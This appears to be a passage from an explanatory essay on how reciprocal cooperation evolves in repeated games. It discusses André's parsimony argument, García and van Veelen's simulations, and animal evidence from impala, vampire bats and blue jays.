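These closer strategies include A itself, so A′ must do strictly better against the residents than the residents do against each other. It must also do better than every simpler mutant, because those would arise first. An equilibrium is evolutionarily parsimonious if a series of such steps leads to it from a given ancestor.

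André measures the distance between two automata by counting their differences in states, moves and transitions. ALLC is one change away from ALLD, and TFT is four changes away from either. Because ALLD is a Nash equilibrium, no mutant can earn more against ALLD than ALLD earns against itself. With the running payoffs, ALLD earns 1 against itself and TFT earns 0.75 against it, so TFT cannot evolve from ALLD. STFT also fails because it only matches ALLD's payoff. Starting from ALLC does not help, since TFT only matches ALLC's payoff there, while ALLD is closer and earns more.

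Reciprocity can still evolve in a different game. Suppose an investor and a responder meet for ten rounds on average, in one of three equally likely situations that only the responder can tell apart. In a "trust" situation, the investor loses 1 by investing and the responder gains 3, of which the responder may return 2. In an "inefficient" situation, the investor loses 1 by investing and the responder gains nothing. In a "by-product" situation, investing automatically gives the investor 1 and the responder 3.

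At first nobody invests and nobody rewards. An investor who always invests would gain 10 in by-product situations and lose 10 in each of the other two, for an average of −3.3. One who tries a single investment and continues only if it brings a gain would gain 10 and lose 1 twice, for an average of 2.7. So the conditional strategy spreads even though no responder rewards anyone. Responders who never reward then average 11, because investors soon stop investing in them in trust situations. Those who always reward average 0, and those who reward only in trust situations average 13.3. Selective rewarding therefore spreads too, and together with conditional investing it produces reciprocal cooperation.

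André therefore expects reciprocity to evolve where individuals already had some common interest that made it worthwhile to test a partner and respond to the result. He also expects cooperation in trust situations to be either complete or absent. Partial cooperation, such as cooperating only in even-numbered rounds, can be an equilibrium, but the ability to tell even rounds from odd ones is useless until others have it too.

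### Exploration, sophistication and the animal evidence

García and van Veelen also think the way new strategies arise is decisive. They argue that this exploration matters more than how sophisticated strategies are, because no strategy is safe from indirect invasions. Their theorem shows that sophistication cannot stop the cycles, but not that it has no effect on how long each phase lasts. A longer memory, for instance, can lower the benefit at which cooperation usually evolves. The evidence that exploration matters is better, since changes in mutation alone turned mostly cooperative populations into defecting ones and the reverse.

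The dispute with André is mainly about neutral steps. His condition excludes them, but they started most exits from equilibrium in García and van Veelen's simulations. Once a neutral mutant has drifted to a quarter of the population, it is no longer rare and the selection it causes is no longer weak. However, conditional behaviour is easy to acquire in those simulations, because one mutation adds a state and another connects it. An animal may need to recognise its partner, remember what the partner did and adjust its behaviour, and none of these abilities helps it reciprocate without the others.

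André also objects to measuring the distance between strategies by García and Traulsen's digits, which place ALLD closer to TFT than to ALLC. He is right that a machine with one fixed response is easier to turn into one with a different fixed response than into one that can observe and react. But his own conclusions then also depend on a choice of representation, and he acknowledges that no simple model can measure the true distance.

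Evidence from animals partly supports his scepticism. Peter Hammerstein, who with Selten had challenged the claim that TFT is an ESS, wrote in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003) that three decades of research had produced only a modest number of examples of reciprocity in animals, with little evidence even among primates. The clearest cases involved quick exchanges. Impala take turns grooming each other and receive about as much as they give. Black hamlets, fish that produce both eggs and sperm, hand over their eggs in small batches and alternate between male and female roles.

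The evidence was weaker for the best-known example of slower exchange, food sharing among vampire bats. Females that fail to find blood receive some from others, more often from bats they have helped before. But the experiment did not test whether a bat that refused to give would later receive less. Bats might simply favour certain companions, perhaps through a mechanism that evolved for recognising relatives.

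Other explanations could also account for the rarity of reciprocity, so rarity alone does not establish André's. Hammerstein emphasised that animals can often leave a partner, whereas the standard game forces them to stay, and that delayed rewards are hard to learn from. In one experiment, blue jays failed to sustain cooperation when its rewards came slightly later than those of defection. They succeeded when the food earned from either choice accumulated in a transparent box before they could eat it. Van Veelen and colleagues found that, without assortment, populations in the iterated game spend most of their time defecting, which could also explain why reciprocity is rare.

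Simulations could distinguish between these explanations by making reciprocity depend on several parts that are useless on their own. Suppose each part arises by neutral mutation but is lost at ten times the rate it is gained. A single part is then present one eleventh of the time, but five independent parts are present together only about 1/160,000 of the time. If real abilities are like this, drift will almost never assemble them, and André is right in practice even though the neutral path exists. If most of the parts already serve other purposes, such as recognising relatives or remembering where food was, a few neutral changes may be enough to produce reciprocity.

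Comparisons between species could test the same point. André's account predicts that reciprocity appears mainly in lineages whose ancestors already benefited from testing partners, and that stable but arbitrary patterns of partial cooperation are absent. If populations move between equilibria mainly along neutral paths, such a history should matter less than assortment and the supply of mutants, and partial cooperation should sometimes occur. An experiment with people, who already have the necessary abilities, could vary how often players must try a random strategy. Tkadlec and colleagues' model predicts that cooperation would rise if players did so a few per cent of the time, even if the benefit of cooperation were less than twice its cost.
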